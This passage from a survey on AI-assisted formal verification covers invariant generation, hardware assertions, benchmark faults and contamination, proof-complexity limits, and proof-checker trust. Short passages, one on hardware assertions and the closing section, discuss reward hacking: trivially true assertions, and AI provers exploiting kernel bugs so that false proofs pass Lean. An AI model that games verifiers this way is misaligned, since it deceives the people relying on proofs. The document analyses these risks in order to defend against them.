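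Even if the network meets both conditions on every recorded step, it may break them on other steps. The researchers therefore round its weights so that it uses only whole-number arithmetic, and use an SMT solver to search for any step that breaks either condition. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and try again. If no such step exists, the property holds on runs of every length, even though the solver checks only one step at a time. The step check for loop invariants works the same way.

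Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks, made by varying the size of ten hardware designs. They compared it with ABC and nuXmv, two leading academic model checkers, and with an unnamed commercial tool. Each had up to five hours per task.

| Design | Tasks | Neural method | Commercial tool | nuXmv | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Seg | 30 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Gray | 33 | 33 | 22 | 24 | 13 |
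| Delay | 32 | 32 | 19 | 24 | 6 |
| VGA | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| UARTt | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five others | 79 | 75 | 77 | 46 | 17 |
| Total | 194 | 180 | 156 | 117 | 57 |

(A second commercial tool solved none of the tasks.)

The neural method needed less than eight minutes per task to solve as many tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. But its lead over the commercial tool comes entirely from the first three designs. On the other seven, the commercial tool solved 97 tasks and the neural method solved 85. Training failed on every VGA task because it got stuck before the error reached zero. On UARTt, a circuit that sends out stored bits one at a time, the other tools finished in under a second, while the neural method took a few minutes.

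The networks were tiny, with 13 neurons in their hidden layers, and most took less than a minute to train. Checking them usually took longer than training them. The method can prove only that a property holds. If the property is false, no ranking function exists, and engineers need another tool to find a run that violates it.

More recent work uses language models to help existing model checkers. In *NeuroAbs* (2026), a language model rewrites parts of a hardware design in a simpler form, and Z3 checks that the simpler version still allows everything the original could do. Any safety property that holds for the simpler version must therefore hold for the original. A violation in the simpler version may be a false alarm, since that version can also do things the original can't. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) applies SATLUTION's approach to IC3, a widely used model-checking algorithm. A language model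 changes the algorithm's rules of thumb, and each change has to pass checks on the proofs and counterexamples that the new version produces.

### When an invariant helps, and when it costs time

We saw that GPT-5.2's invariants helped a conventional verifier settle 21 more programs in 60 seconds but only one more in 500 seconds. Many of its other invariants were true but too weak, like those in the first section. A strong invariant can settle a question at once. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the verifier has to show that a number x never equals 700. It is enough to know that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, because 700 is divisible by 7.

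Asking for eight candidates per program helped a little, raising the gain from 21 programs to 25 at 60 seconds and from one to three at 500 seconds. The gain was larger on a separate set of programs that the same verifier, UAutomizer, couldn't settle in ten minutes. With GPT-5.2's invariants, it settled 24 of them, all within 250 seconds. So language models can do more than speed up easy proofs, but Wei and colleagues' main benchmark contains few programs that would show this.

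A poor suggestion can make verification slower. Wei and colleagues stopped checking an invariant if the check took more than 1.2 times as long as UAutomizer had needed for the original problem. Most failures were timeouts, so a user who waited on a failed suggestion would often have lost time.

GPT-5.2's invariants led to answers for 710 programs in 500 seconds, and UAutomizer alone could settle all but one of these. Invariants from Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, led to answers for 342. Anyone who replaced plain UAutomizer with the Llama combination would have lost more than half of its results. Running the plain verifier at the same time and taking whichever answer comes first is safer, but it uses more computing power.

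Other tools use a language model's failed suggestions as feedback. ESBMC, a model checker for software, uses k-induction, which assumes that a property has held for the last k steps and tries to prove that it holds at the next one. This can fail for a true property, because the assumption also allows states that the program never reaches. In *ESBMC* (2026), a language model proposes invariants to rule those states out. ESBMC tries to prove each invariant, adds it to the assumptions if it succeeds, and otherwise returns it to the language model for correction.

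The way an invariant is written matters too. Verifiers often produce invariants as long lists of cases, which make poor training data. In one case from *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), a language model condensed such a list into a single range, and the verifier then finished 3.47 times faster.

### Assertions for hardware

An invariant describes a program at a single moment. Chip designers also need to say how different moments relate, and they usually do this with SystemVerilog assertions, which use ideas from temporal logic. For example,

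```
req |-> ##[1:3] ack
```

means that whenever the signal `req` (a request) is on, `ack` (an acknowledgement) must be on between one and three clock cycles later. Engineers want language models to write such assertions from a design's documentation, and a formal tool can then check them against the design.

The tool's acceptance of an assertion is weaker evidence here than its acceptance of an invariant. If no request can occur in the design, the assertion above is true but tests nothing. Other assertions, such as "`ack` is either on or off", are true of every design. *AssertLLM2* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks can overestimate how useful the models are, because they mostly counted assertions that were well-formed and provable.

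A rejection is ambiguous as well, since either the assertion or the design could be wrong. Benchmarks avoid this by supplying a trusted reference design, which engineers on a new project don't have. If they use the model to write assertions from the design's own code, the assertions may describe a bug as intended behaviour, and the formal tool will accept them.

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) lists two further tests. Coverage measures how much of the design the assertions involve, although an assertion can mention many signals and still specify the wrong behaviour. Mutation testing introduces deliberate errors into a correct design and counts how many the assertions catch. If a mutation made the acknowledgement in our design come after four cycles, the assertion about `req` would catch the error, while "`ack` is either on or off" would still pass.

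A tool can also check whether a model's assertion is logically equivalent to a reference assertion, but only if someone has already written a correct one. The benchmark in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) includes such checks, and the paper's method scored 22.7 percentage points higher on average than the best general-purpose model.

### What theorem proving had

The clearest difference is again the supply of examples. *FVEval* (2024), a benchmark for hardware assertions, reports difficulty assembling varied problems because few reliable designs and formal test set-ups are public. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) compares five assertion benchmarks of 20 to 100 items each, whereas the vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000. For invariants, Wei and colleagues had to generate 3,589 training programs with GPT-4o and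 collect the invariants that UAutomizer found for them. Training a small model on this data raised the number of invariants the verifier could confirm from 419 to 431.

SAT solving had both a large public collection of problems and verified checkers, and agents have made more progress there than in any other branch. But even in SAT solving, little of what they produce carries over from one problem to the next, whereas a lemma in Mathlib is available for every later proof. Only 27 of the 189 specialised solvers attempted formulas from more than half of the other families. Giacobbe and colleagues train a new network for each task, which protects them from biased training data but also means that a proof about one chip doesn't help with another.

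A theorem prover is given the statement it has to prove, so when Lean accepts its proof, the task is done. SAT solvers and model checkers have the same advantage. A model that writes assertions about a chip has to choose the statements itself, and if its only reward is the formal tool's approval, it can earn it with assertions that are true of any chip.

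## What do the benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Researchers now have plenty of benchmarks for proving theorems and verifying small programs, and AI systems have solved nearly all the problems in several of them. Benchmarks for model checking, concurrent programs and proof maintenance are still scarce. Scores are also hard to interpret, because many benchmarks contain faulty problems and the number of attempts allowed varies widely between papers.

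### Where there are enough benchmarks

Stock and colleagues reported a lack of standard benchmarks in work from 2019 to 2023. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues still found fewer than 1,000 tasks in even the largest verification benchmarks, while LeanDojo, a theorem-proving collection, had 98,734 theorems from Mathlib. Their own vericoding benchmark closed much of that gap for short programs.

In the table below, miniF2F is a set of 488 problems from textbooks and mathematics competitions, and *TLA+-Bench* (2026) covers TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. TLA+'s model checker, TLC, checks finite versions of a system. "Saturated" means that the best systems solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks.

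| Benchmark | Area and language | Size | Source of the tasks | Who wrote the formal statements | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Mathematics; Lean and others | 488 | Textbooks and competitions | People | Yes |
| PutnamBench | Mathematics; Lean, Isabelle, Rocq | 672 in Lean | Putnam competition | People | Yes, in Lean |
| DafnyBench | Programs; Dafny | 782 | GitHub and older benchmarks | Came with the programs | Nearly (89% in 2025) |
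| Vericoding | Programs; Dafny, Verus, Lean | 12,504 | Exercises, library documentation, older benchmarks | People and language models | Nearly, on 423 Lean tasks (95%) |
| CLEVER | Programs; Lean | 161 | Python exercises | People | Nearly, on the sound tasks |
| Verina | Programs; Lean | 189 | Programming problems | People | Yes, by a company's figures |
| AlgoVeri | Programs; Dafny, Verus, Lean | 77 | Textbook algorithms | Experts | No (43% at best) |
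| VeriSoftBench | Proofs in large projects; Lean | 500 | 23 open-source projects | The projects' developers | On 100 tasks; unknown for the rest |
| Vero | Whole repositories; Lean | 43 | Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq repositories | Language models, with human review | No (27 of 43) |
| TLA+-Bench | Model checking; TLA+ | 1,300 | 13 public repositories | The repositories' authors | No (28% on 111 tasks) |

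### Where they are still scarce

Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, report that only 403 of the specifications in TLA+-Bench come with a set-up that passes the model checker. Only 146 of those describe systems, and the other 257 are small helper modules. For hardware assertions, the main other use of temporal properties, we saw benchmarks of only 20 to 100 items.

Ye and colleagues say that concurrent and temporal protocols are the main kind of code missing from Vero, because existing formalisations don't fit into a Lean project of moderate size. For concurrency, Kan and colleagues used the lemmas of Iris as their benchmark.

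Coverage of whole repositories has improved. Besides VeriSoftBench, Ye and colleagues list RVBench, with 755 tasks from four Verus projects, and VeruSAGE-Bench, with 849 tasks from eight. All three supply the code and require only proofs, whereas Vero may require an agent to write both.

*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) introduces a first benchmark for proof maintenance. The researchers made 458 behaviour-preserving changes to Verina's programs, such as moving a function's body into a helper function. Lean first confirmed that the old and new programs agree on every input. The researchers then checked the old proof, unchanged, against the new program.

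When the change moved code into a helper, only 4.3% of Verina's own proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of the proofs by three specialised AI provers. But replacing one name fixed 51 of the 54 broken Verina proofs on which the researchers tried this, and 58 of the 85 broken AI proofs. Verina supplies only 46 proofs, mostly for one-line programs, so these results are weak evidence about large projects. They also don't cover changes to what a program does, which can require a new argument.

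None of the benchmarks in the table involves proving anything about an AI system. Neural-network verifiers have a competition of their own.

### Faulty problems

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a benchmark can score proofs correctly even when its formal statements don't match the intended problems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the English and Lean versions of every problem in miniF2F. They found discrepancies in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the 488 problems (3.3%) couldn't be proved, for example because of a missing bracket.

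Many of the other faulty statements were easier than the original problems. Some left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption. The researchers published one corrected version and a harder one that restores the competition wording, so that a prover may have to choose the right answer before proving it. They gave each prover 32 attempts per problem:

| Prover | Original test set | Corrected | Competition wording |
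|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Two effects produced these figures. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 8 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable, which raised its score, but its success rate on the 45 that had been simplified most fell from 93% to 80%. The five provers tested ranked in the same order on all three versions, so the errors distorted the scores more than the ranking.

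Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks (including miniF2F) and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration of the fault. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of those 398. The same problem can appear in several variants and trigger several warnings, so these counts aren't error rates.

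Many warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic. In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero, so a statement that looks right can mean something else.

Other problems were wrong before anyone translated them. One in ProverBench gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. The left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u. It gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

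Ammanamanchi and colleagues also corrected 20 unprovable problems by hand. Two provers that had solved none of them then solved three and two.

How many errors an audit finds depends on how thorough it is. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) used automatic tests on generated inputs and reported 18 faulty entries in CLEVER and 16 in Verina. Sosso and colleagues used three AI agents to search CLEVER and reported 80 arguably wrong specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of them. Verina's 16 may therefore be an undercount too.

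CLEVER requires a model to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. In 13 further entries, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, so a model could fail by choosing a different reading from the reference's. The best agents completed the whole task on 59 of the 161 entries under CLEVER's own rules, but on up to 96% of the entries with sound specifications.

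AI agents can help with such audits. In Vero, an agent may submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that the reference code violates it. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't expose a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to meet. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for Verus, addresses that problem by testing whether each specification rejects wrong outputs. At least two experts also review every task.

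### Contamination

A model's training data may already contain the answers to a benchmark, a problem researchers call contamination. Public proof libraries make contamination hard to avoid. A prover needs to use Mathlib's theorems, but if a test problem is itself a Mathlib theorem, the model may have been trained on its proof. VeriSoftBench has a similar weakness because its tasks come from open-source projects that include the proofs.

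Ye and colleagues reduced the risk of models using memorized proofs by translating Vero's tasks into Lean, where no proofs of them were public. But 13 of the 43 repositories come from other formal languages, so a model could still use an invariant memorized from the original.

Another approach is to rename every variable and function in a task. If a model's score falls, researchers often conclude that it had memorised the original. When Bisharat and colleagues tried this on 111 tasks from TLA+-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28% to 18% and GPT-5's from 9% to 7%.

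Most of that drop came from the grading. TLC looks up properties by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks, at least one required name was missing from the description. In one task, the model had to name a property `BarrierProperty`, which it might guess. After the renaming, the required name was `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, so even a correct answer would fail.

When the researchers compared only the systems' behaviour and ignored the names, the drop shrank to about three points for Claude and zero for GPT-5. Even those three points may not be due to memory, because strange names seem to make a task harder in themselves. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained pairs of open models on different halves of the tasks. Renaming lowered scores on the tasks left out of that training by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 points for Gemma.

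### How many attempts?

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, by the formula given earlier. Two papers could therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same model on the same problem.

The formula can't convert a whole benchmark's score from one number of attempts to another. In Mandiga and Li's tests, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 12.7% of Verina's tasks on its first attempt and 16.4% within five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 12.7% chance of success, five attempts would have solved about 49%. The gain was much smaller because the model kept solving the same easy tasks and failing the same hard ones.

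Papers also limit different things:

| Test | Attempts per task | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding (Bursuc and colleagues) | 5, or 10 for arithmetic with very large numbers | Fixed number of attempts only |
| miniF2F (Ospanov and colleagues) | 32 | Fixed number of attempts only |
| VeriSoftBench (Xin and colleagues) | 8, each with up to 3 repairs | 300 seconds to check a proof |
| Verina proofs (Mandiga and Li) | 5 | 16,000 tokens per attempt, 300 seconds to check |
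| CLEVER, original test | As many as fit | 600 seconds |
| Vero (Ye and colleagues) | One agent run | 90 minutes |

An "attempt" can be a single script or an hour and a half of work by an agent. On VeriSoftBench, a general-purpose model could write up to 32 scripts for one task, including repairs.

A time limit can also favour fast agents. On Vero, GPT-5.5 completed 25 of its 27 repositories in the first 45 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and was often still writing proofs when time ran out. A graph of tasks solved against time or cost is more informative than a single score, because readers can compare systems at the limit that matters to them.

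### What the competitions do

Competitions for conventional solvers dealt with many of these problems long ago. In the SAT Competition, every solver in a track runs on the same machines with the same time limit. This matters because the same solver can score differently on different hardware, as the 2025 winner did when it scored higher on Yu and colleagues' machines. Teams also submit their solvers before they know which formulas the organisers will choose, and many of the formulas are new.

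SMT-COMP, the contest for SMT solvers, takes its problems from a public library. The organisers select the problems after solvers have been submitted and scramble the names and order of the formulas, which makes it harder for a solver to recognise a problem.

SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, also uses public problems. Its organisers ask tools for a witness, such as an invariant or a path to an error, which other programs try to confirm. A tool gains two points for correctly claiming that a program is safe and loses 32 for claiming it wrongly.

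Lean checks every proof, which gives AI provers the equivalent of checked witnesses. Comparisons between provers mostly lack equal resources and unseen problems. New mathematics competitions provide unseen problems, but only a few a year, and AI systems don't all attempt them under the same time limit.

Machine-learning benchmarks also change without much notice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several versions of miniF2F in use and say that papers often don't name the one they tested. Bursuc and colleagues, for instance, cite a score of 99.6% for Seed-Prover. That figure must be for a corrected version, because 13 of the original 244 test problems were unprovable and no prover could have scored above 94.7% on them.

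### A benchmark for several languages

A benchmark shared by several formal languages would need matching specifications, like those Zhao and colleagues used in AlgoVeri, but with definitions adapted to each language's tools.

Including model checkers would be harder because "solved" can mean different things. TLC might check a locking protocol for three processes, while a Lean proof could cover any number. If the protocol fails only with four, TLC would find no error, but the general claim could not be proved in Lean. The benchmark would have to fix the number of processes for every tool or score the two claims separately.

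The grader would also have to accept any correct answer, whatever names it uses. The organisers would need to keep every tool and library at a fixed version and have a steady supply of new problems, since public ones soon end up in training data.

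## What does theory say about learned verification tools?

Mathematicians have proved that no verification tool can settle every question about programs, and that standard SAT solvers need extremely long runs on some fairly short formulas. Both limits hold however much training a tool has had. There is much less theory about how often a learned tool will succeed on the problems people actually give it.

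### Undecidability and incompleteness

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

"Always returns 0" is such a property. Suppose someone had a tool that could decide it for every program. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, they could write a new program that ignores its input, runs P on x and then returns 0. The new program always returns 0 exactly when P stops on x. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

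A trained model is an algorithm too, so the theorem covers it. But the theorem rules out only a tool that always stops with the right answer for every program. A sound tool that sometimes fails to reach an answer, like Dafny's verifier, is still possible. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct. The proof for the summing loop, for example, needed only three checks and a quantity that decreases.

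Programmers can also avoid the hard cases. If they give every loop a fixed number of passes, the program stops. If a system has finitely many states, a model checker can in principle visit them all. In vericoding, the model writes the program itself, so it can choose one that is easy to prove correct, as agents sometimes did on Vero.

Some true claims also cannot be proved from a given set of axioms, a limit called incompleteness. Suppose a fixed set of axioms proved only true statements about programs and could prove that a program runs forever whenever it does. We could then solve the halting problem by running a program while listing all possible proofs, because eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it runs forever would turn up. Since the halting problem cannot be solved, some programs must run forever without the axioms being able to prove it. Adding an axiom can settle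 one such case, but the same argument then applies to the larger set. Kurt Gödel found unprovable truths of arithmetic in 1931 by a different route.

Training can't help a model find a proof that doesn't exist, but this rarely seems to be the obstacle in practice. The failures we have seen so far came mostly from weak invariants, missing lemmas, time limits and faulty specifications. Blaauwbroek and colleagues even treat undecidability as a reason to use machine learning, since mathematics is too varied for people to write good search rules for all of it by hand.

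### Formulas with no short proof

SAT formulas are decidable, because a solver could try every combination of values. The limit here is how long the proofs have to be.

Resolution is a proof system with one rule: from (A or x) and (B or not x), derive (A or B). Take the formula from the section on solvers:

(a or b),  (not a or c),  (not a or not c).

Resolving the last two clauses gives "not a", the clause the solver learned from its conflict. Adding the clause "not b" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Resolution then derives b from "not a" and (a or b), and from b and "not b" it derives the empty clause, which no values can satisfy.

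Buss and Nordström (2019) explain in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* that every run of a basic clause-learning solver on an unsatisfiable formula corresponds to a resolution proof, so the run can't be shorter than the shortest such proof.

The best-known hard formulas encode the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with at most one in each. A variable xₚₕ is true if pigeon p is in hole h. Each pigeon has a clause requiring it to be in some hole, and each pair of pigeons has a clause for every hole, forbidding both from being in it. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which is tiny for a modern solver.

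Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs of these formulas. *Resolution Trees with Lemmas* (2008) states the lower bound as 2^Ω(n), meaning the length grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. It also cites resolution proofs of size n² · 2ⁿ, so the shortest proofs are no longer than that.

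Machine learning can't remove this limit by choosing better variables to guess. Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2011) point out in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* that such formulas are intractable "even with a perfect branching function". Learned rules about when to restart or which clauses to keep can't remove the limit either, because the run still corresponds to a resolution proof.

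This argument has two gaps. Solvers also simplify formulas before and during the search, and some simplifications go beyond resolution, though Buss and Nordström say that formulas with long resolution proofs are often hard in practice anyway. The argument also has little bearing on satisfiable formulas, where a solver could happen to choose the right values immediately.

### Stronger proof systems

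Extended resolution adds the power to define new variables, and this makes short proofs of the pigeonhole principle possible. Stephen Cook found a way to do it in the 1970s. Number the pigeons from 0 to n and the holes from 1 to n. For every other pigeon p and hole h, define

x′ₚₕ = xₚₕ or (xₙₕ and xₚₙ).

In words, the proof removes pigeon n and hole n. If another pigeon was in hole n, the proof moves it to the hole that pigeon n left. The new variables describe n pigeons in n − 1 holes, so the proof can repeat the step until two pigeons and one hole remain.

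*Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) shortens Cook's proof by using more new variables to express "at most one pigeon per hole" compactly. The proof's length then grows as n³ instead of n⁴.

| Holes | Known resolution proofs, clauses (about) | Cook's proof, clauses added | Grosof and colleagues, clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,000 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
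| 20 | 419 million | 49,420 | 18,307 |
| 100 | 10³⁴ | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 |

(The figures come from the formulas in the two papers.)

They also ran two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, for up to ten minutes per formula. The solvers' proofs grew exponentially and were far longer than either handmade proof once there were more than ten holes.

Another approach is to reason with inequalities. Each pigeon is in at least one hole, so the variables add up to at least n + 1, but each hole has at most one pigeon, so they also add up to at most n, which is a contradiction. One of the specialised solvers written by GPT-5.6 Sol used the same counting argument for rooks on a chessboard. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2017) instead translates the formula into an optimisation problem, and proves that a polynomial number of steps is then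 enough for the pigeonhole principle.

A learned tool could therefore avoid Haken's limit by suggesting new definitions or a different kind of reasoning. DRAT, the standard proof format for SAT solvers, allows new definitions, so an ordinary checker can accept proofs that use them. But a person or program still has to find a useful definition. Buss and Nordström reported in 2019 that attempts to build counting into clause-learning solvers while still producing practical DRAT proofs had failed.

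### Short proofs that are hard to find

Many formulas do have short resolution proofs, and a better branching rule could make a large difference for them. Buss and Nordström describe results showing that a clause-learning solver can get within a polynomial factor of the shortest resolution proof if it always branches on the right variable and never deletes a learned clause. Real solvers delete most of the clauses they learn, and the results depend on choosing variables with the proof already known.

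Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find short resolution proofs whenever they exist, so every practical branching rule, learned or handwritten, fails on some formulas that have short proofs. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

A rule can still work very well on one kind of formula. Beame and colleagues used the original description of a problem, such as a graph of dependencies between tasks, to find a good order for the solver's guesses. This made the solver zChaff exponentially faster on two families of formulas. The order was hard to see from the clauses alone, which suggests a learned rule might do better if it also received the original description.

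### The 4/δ bound

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, tried to predict how long a language model and a verifier will need to produce a verified program. The four stages in their model are generating code, compiling it, finding invariants, and proving the result with an SMT solver. The system retries each stage until it succeeds, then moves to the next. Each attempt succeeds with probability δ.

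Let m be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − δ it leaves the system where it started. So

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m,  which gives m = 1/δ.

Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, so with δ = 0.2 the whole process takes an average of 20 attempts, five per stage. The theorem assumes that each attempt succeeds with probability exactly δ. If the probability is instead at least 0.2 on every attempt, regardless of earlier outcomes, the expected total is at most 20.

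Some runs take much longer than the average. The chance of needing more than k attempts is the chance of getting fewer than four successes in k attempts:

Σ C(k, i) · δⁱ · (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 3,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of k. With δ = 0.2, about 2.8% of runs would need more than 40.

Dantas and colleagues give a simpler bound, α(1 − δ)ᵏ with α fixed, but it is wrong because the sum above contains a factor that grows like k³. With δ = 0.2, their α is at most about 20, so fewer than 0.06% of runs should need more than 47 attempts, but about 1% did in their own simulation. The sum is therefore the better choice for setting a time limit. The paper also gives 4/δ − 3 as an exact average, which can't be right either, since it equals one attempt when δ = 1, and four stages need at least four.

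Dantas and colleagues ran 90,000 simulations, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ. For δ = 0.2, the average was 19.914 attempts. They present the close match with the theory's predictions as strong support for the theory, but the simulation drew the number of attempts at each stage from the same probability distribution that the theorem assumes, and it involved no language model, verifier or program. The match confirms the formula for the average, and the researchers leave tests with real language models to future work.

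### When attempts are correlated or the claim is false

The weak point is the assumption that δ is the same for every problem and every attempt. Suppose the average success rate is 0.2, but half of the problems have a rate of 0.38 and the other half 0.02. The easier half takes about 10.5 attempts on average and the harder half takes 200, so the overall average is about 105, compared with 20 if every problem had a rate of 0.2. If the rates are 0.4 and 0, half of the runs never finish.

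Real provers behave more like this than like the model. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, for example, kept failing on the same Verina tasks. One value that Dantas and colleagues offer for δ is 0.657, the share of theorems that the tools Baldur and Thor could prove between them. That share is no reason to expect the tools to succeed on the remaining 34.3%, however often they try.

Stages can also depend on each other. If the model generates code that compiles but contains a bug, the last stage can't succeed until the system goes back and changes the code, but the chain in the paper never returns to an earlier stage.

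If the claim is false, a sound verifier rejects every attempt, so δ is zero. Dantas and colleagues' statement that such systems "will virtually always converge" therefore can't hold for false claims unless the verifier is unsound. A user also can't tell from failures alone that a claim is false. If δ were 0.2, the probability of 20 failures in a row at one stage would be only about 1.2%. Such a run is good evidence that δ is lower than 0.2, but the claim could still be true and very hard to prove. This is why it helps that AlphaProof and Seed-Prover 1.5 also try to disprove statements.

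Even when δ is above zero, it can be so small that the guarantee is worthless. A program that types random characters has some chance of producing any given proof, so by the theorem it will eventually succeed. But for a proof of 100 characters from an alphabet of 50, its chance per attempt is 50⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem takes the size of δ as given.

### Guarantees from sample problems

Learning theory offers a more useful kind of guarantee for choosing a solver or its settings. Suppose an engineer has N possible settings and tests each on m sample problems, stopping every run after H seconds. If the samples are independent draws from the same source as the future problems, and

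m ≥ (H² / 2ε²) · ln(2N / η),

then with probability at least 1 − η, every setting's average time on the samples is within ε seconds of its true average. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray. The setting that did best on the samples is then at most 2ε seconds slower, on average, than the best of the N.

For example, with 1,000 settings, a limit of 60 seconds, ε = 3 and η = 0.05, about 2,120 problems are enough. A million settings need only about 3,500 problems, because N appears inside a logarithm. When settings vary continuously, N is infinite, and the theory replaces ln N with a measure of how flexible the family of settings is.

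The bound becomes useless when an agent can rewrite the solver's code. A change of 10 kilobytes allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, for which the formula requires about 11 million problems, and SATLUTION's agents had 400. But if the developers pick one solver first and then test it on fresh problems, N is 1 and about 740 problems give the same precision. Separate test problems, like the 2025 competition formulas that Yu and colleagues used to test their solvers, are therefore much better evidence than the problems the agents used for tuning.

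All this holds only for problems from the same source. If up to 10% of future problems come from somewhere else, the average can change by at most 10% of the time limit, or six seconds in the example. If all of them do, the only bound the theory gives on the average is the time limit. Renaming variables and reordering clauses was enough to cause this problem for one of the specialised SAT solvers.

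The guarantee also covers only average performance, so the chosen setting may still fail on the formula an engineer cares about. Even the best of the N settings may be poor. None of this affects soundness, as long as the tool is sound under every setting.

### What theory can't yet predict

Even for conventional solvers, theory explains little of what happens in practice. Buss and Nordström note that solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, while some formulas with a few hundred are too hard for any solver. Nobody has a good explanation of why the large ones are easy. Very few theorems cover the branching rules that solvers actually use, and it is an open question whether a solver needs restarts to match the power of resolution.

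For language models, the most important gap in the theory is that it can't predict which proofs a model will find. The length of the shortest proof isn't enough, because a short proof can be harder to find than a long, routine one. Existing theorems also don't let us derive δ from a model's training data, calculate how much an error message raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds, or determine when to stop trying to prove a claim and start looking for a counterexample.

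Developers have to measure these things instead, mostly as success rates over many problems. A 95% success rate doesn't show which 5% of problems the tool will fail on. On Vero, the number of extra lemmas in a chain was a useful clue, but people usually learn it only after someone has found a proof.

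## Can a proof checker be trusted when an AI writes the proof?

In July 2026, a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and a second, independent checker. Lean's developers fixed the bugs and have since released checkers with their own correctness proofs. Mathematicians relied on one of these in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis written with Claude. The proof is far too long for anyone to read.

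### What a Lean proof depends on

Lean's kernel checks proofs in a fully explicit form. Suppose h is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A. Applying h to a then gives a proof of B. The kernel checks that a proves exactly the statement h requires, and it checks every other step in the same way. A faulty tactic or a language model's mistake therefore can't produce a false theorem as long as the kernel works correctly.

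The kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean. A small program has less code that could contain bugs, and other programmers can write their own version from scratch.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold. Besides the kernel and the logic it implements, it includes:

- Axioms. Mathlib rests on three standard ones, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file can declare others, and that `sorry` lets through everything built on an unproved lemma. Lean can list what a theorem assumes, which exposes both. Some tactics also leave part of the checking to Lean's compiler.
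- Definitions. If a library defined "prime" wrongly, the kernel would correctly check theorems about the wrong numbers.
- The compiler, the hardware and the runtime, which is the supporting code that a compiled program needs, for example to manage memory. A fault in any of them could make a correct kernel give a wrong answer.

Lean is also a general programming language, and building a proof runs code from its source files. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code in those files can spoil the verification or delete a user's data. Anyone who distrusts the author should therefore check the proof separately from its source.

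### Why an AI author is a harder test

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, state the usual assumption that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. This assumption holds only if the kernel has no bugs that a proof can exploit.

A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to hit such a bug. But when a prover is rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts, an attempt that happened to exploit a bug would be rewarded like a real proof, and training would make similar attempts more likely. Provers also make far more attempts than a person could.

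A second checker helps less against an author who is looking for bugs than against honest mistakes. If each checker misses one honest mistake in a thousand and their bugs are unrelated, together they would miss about one in a million. But an author who knows of a bug in each checker can exploit both in a single proof, so that estimate no longer applies.

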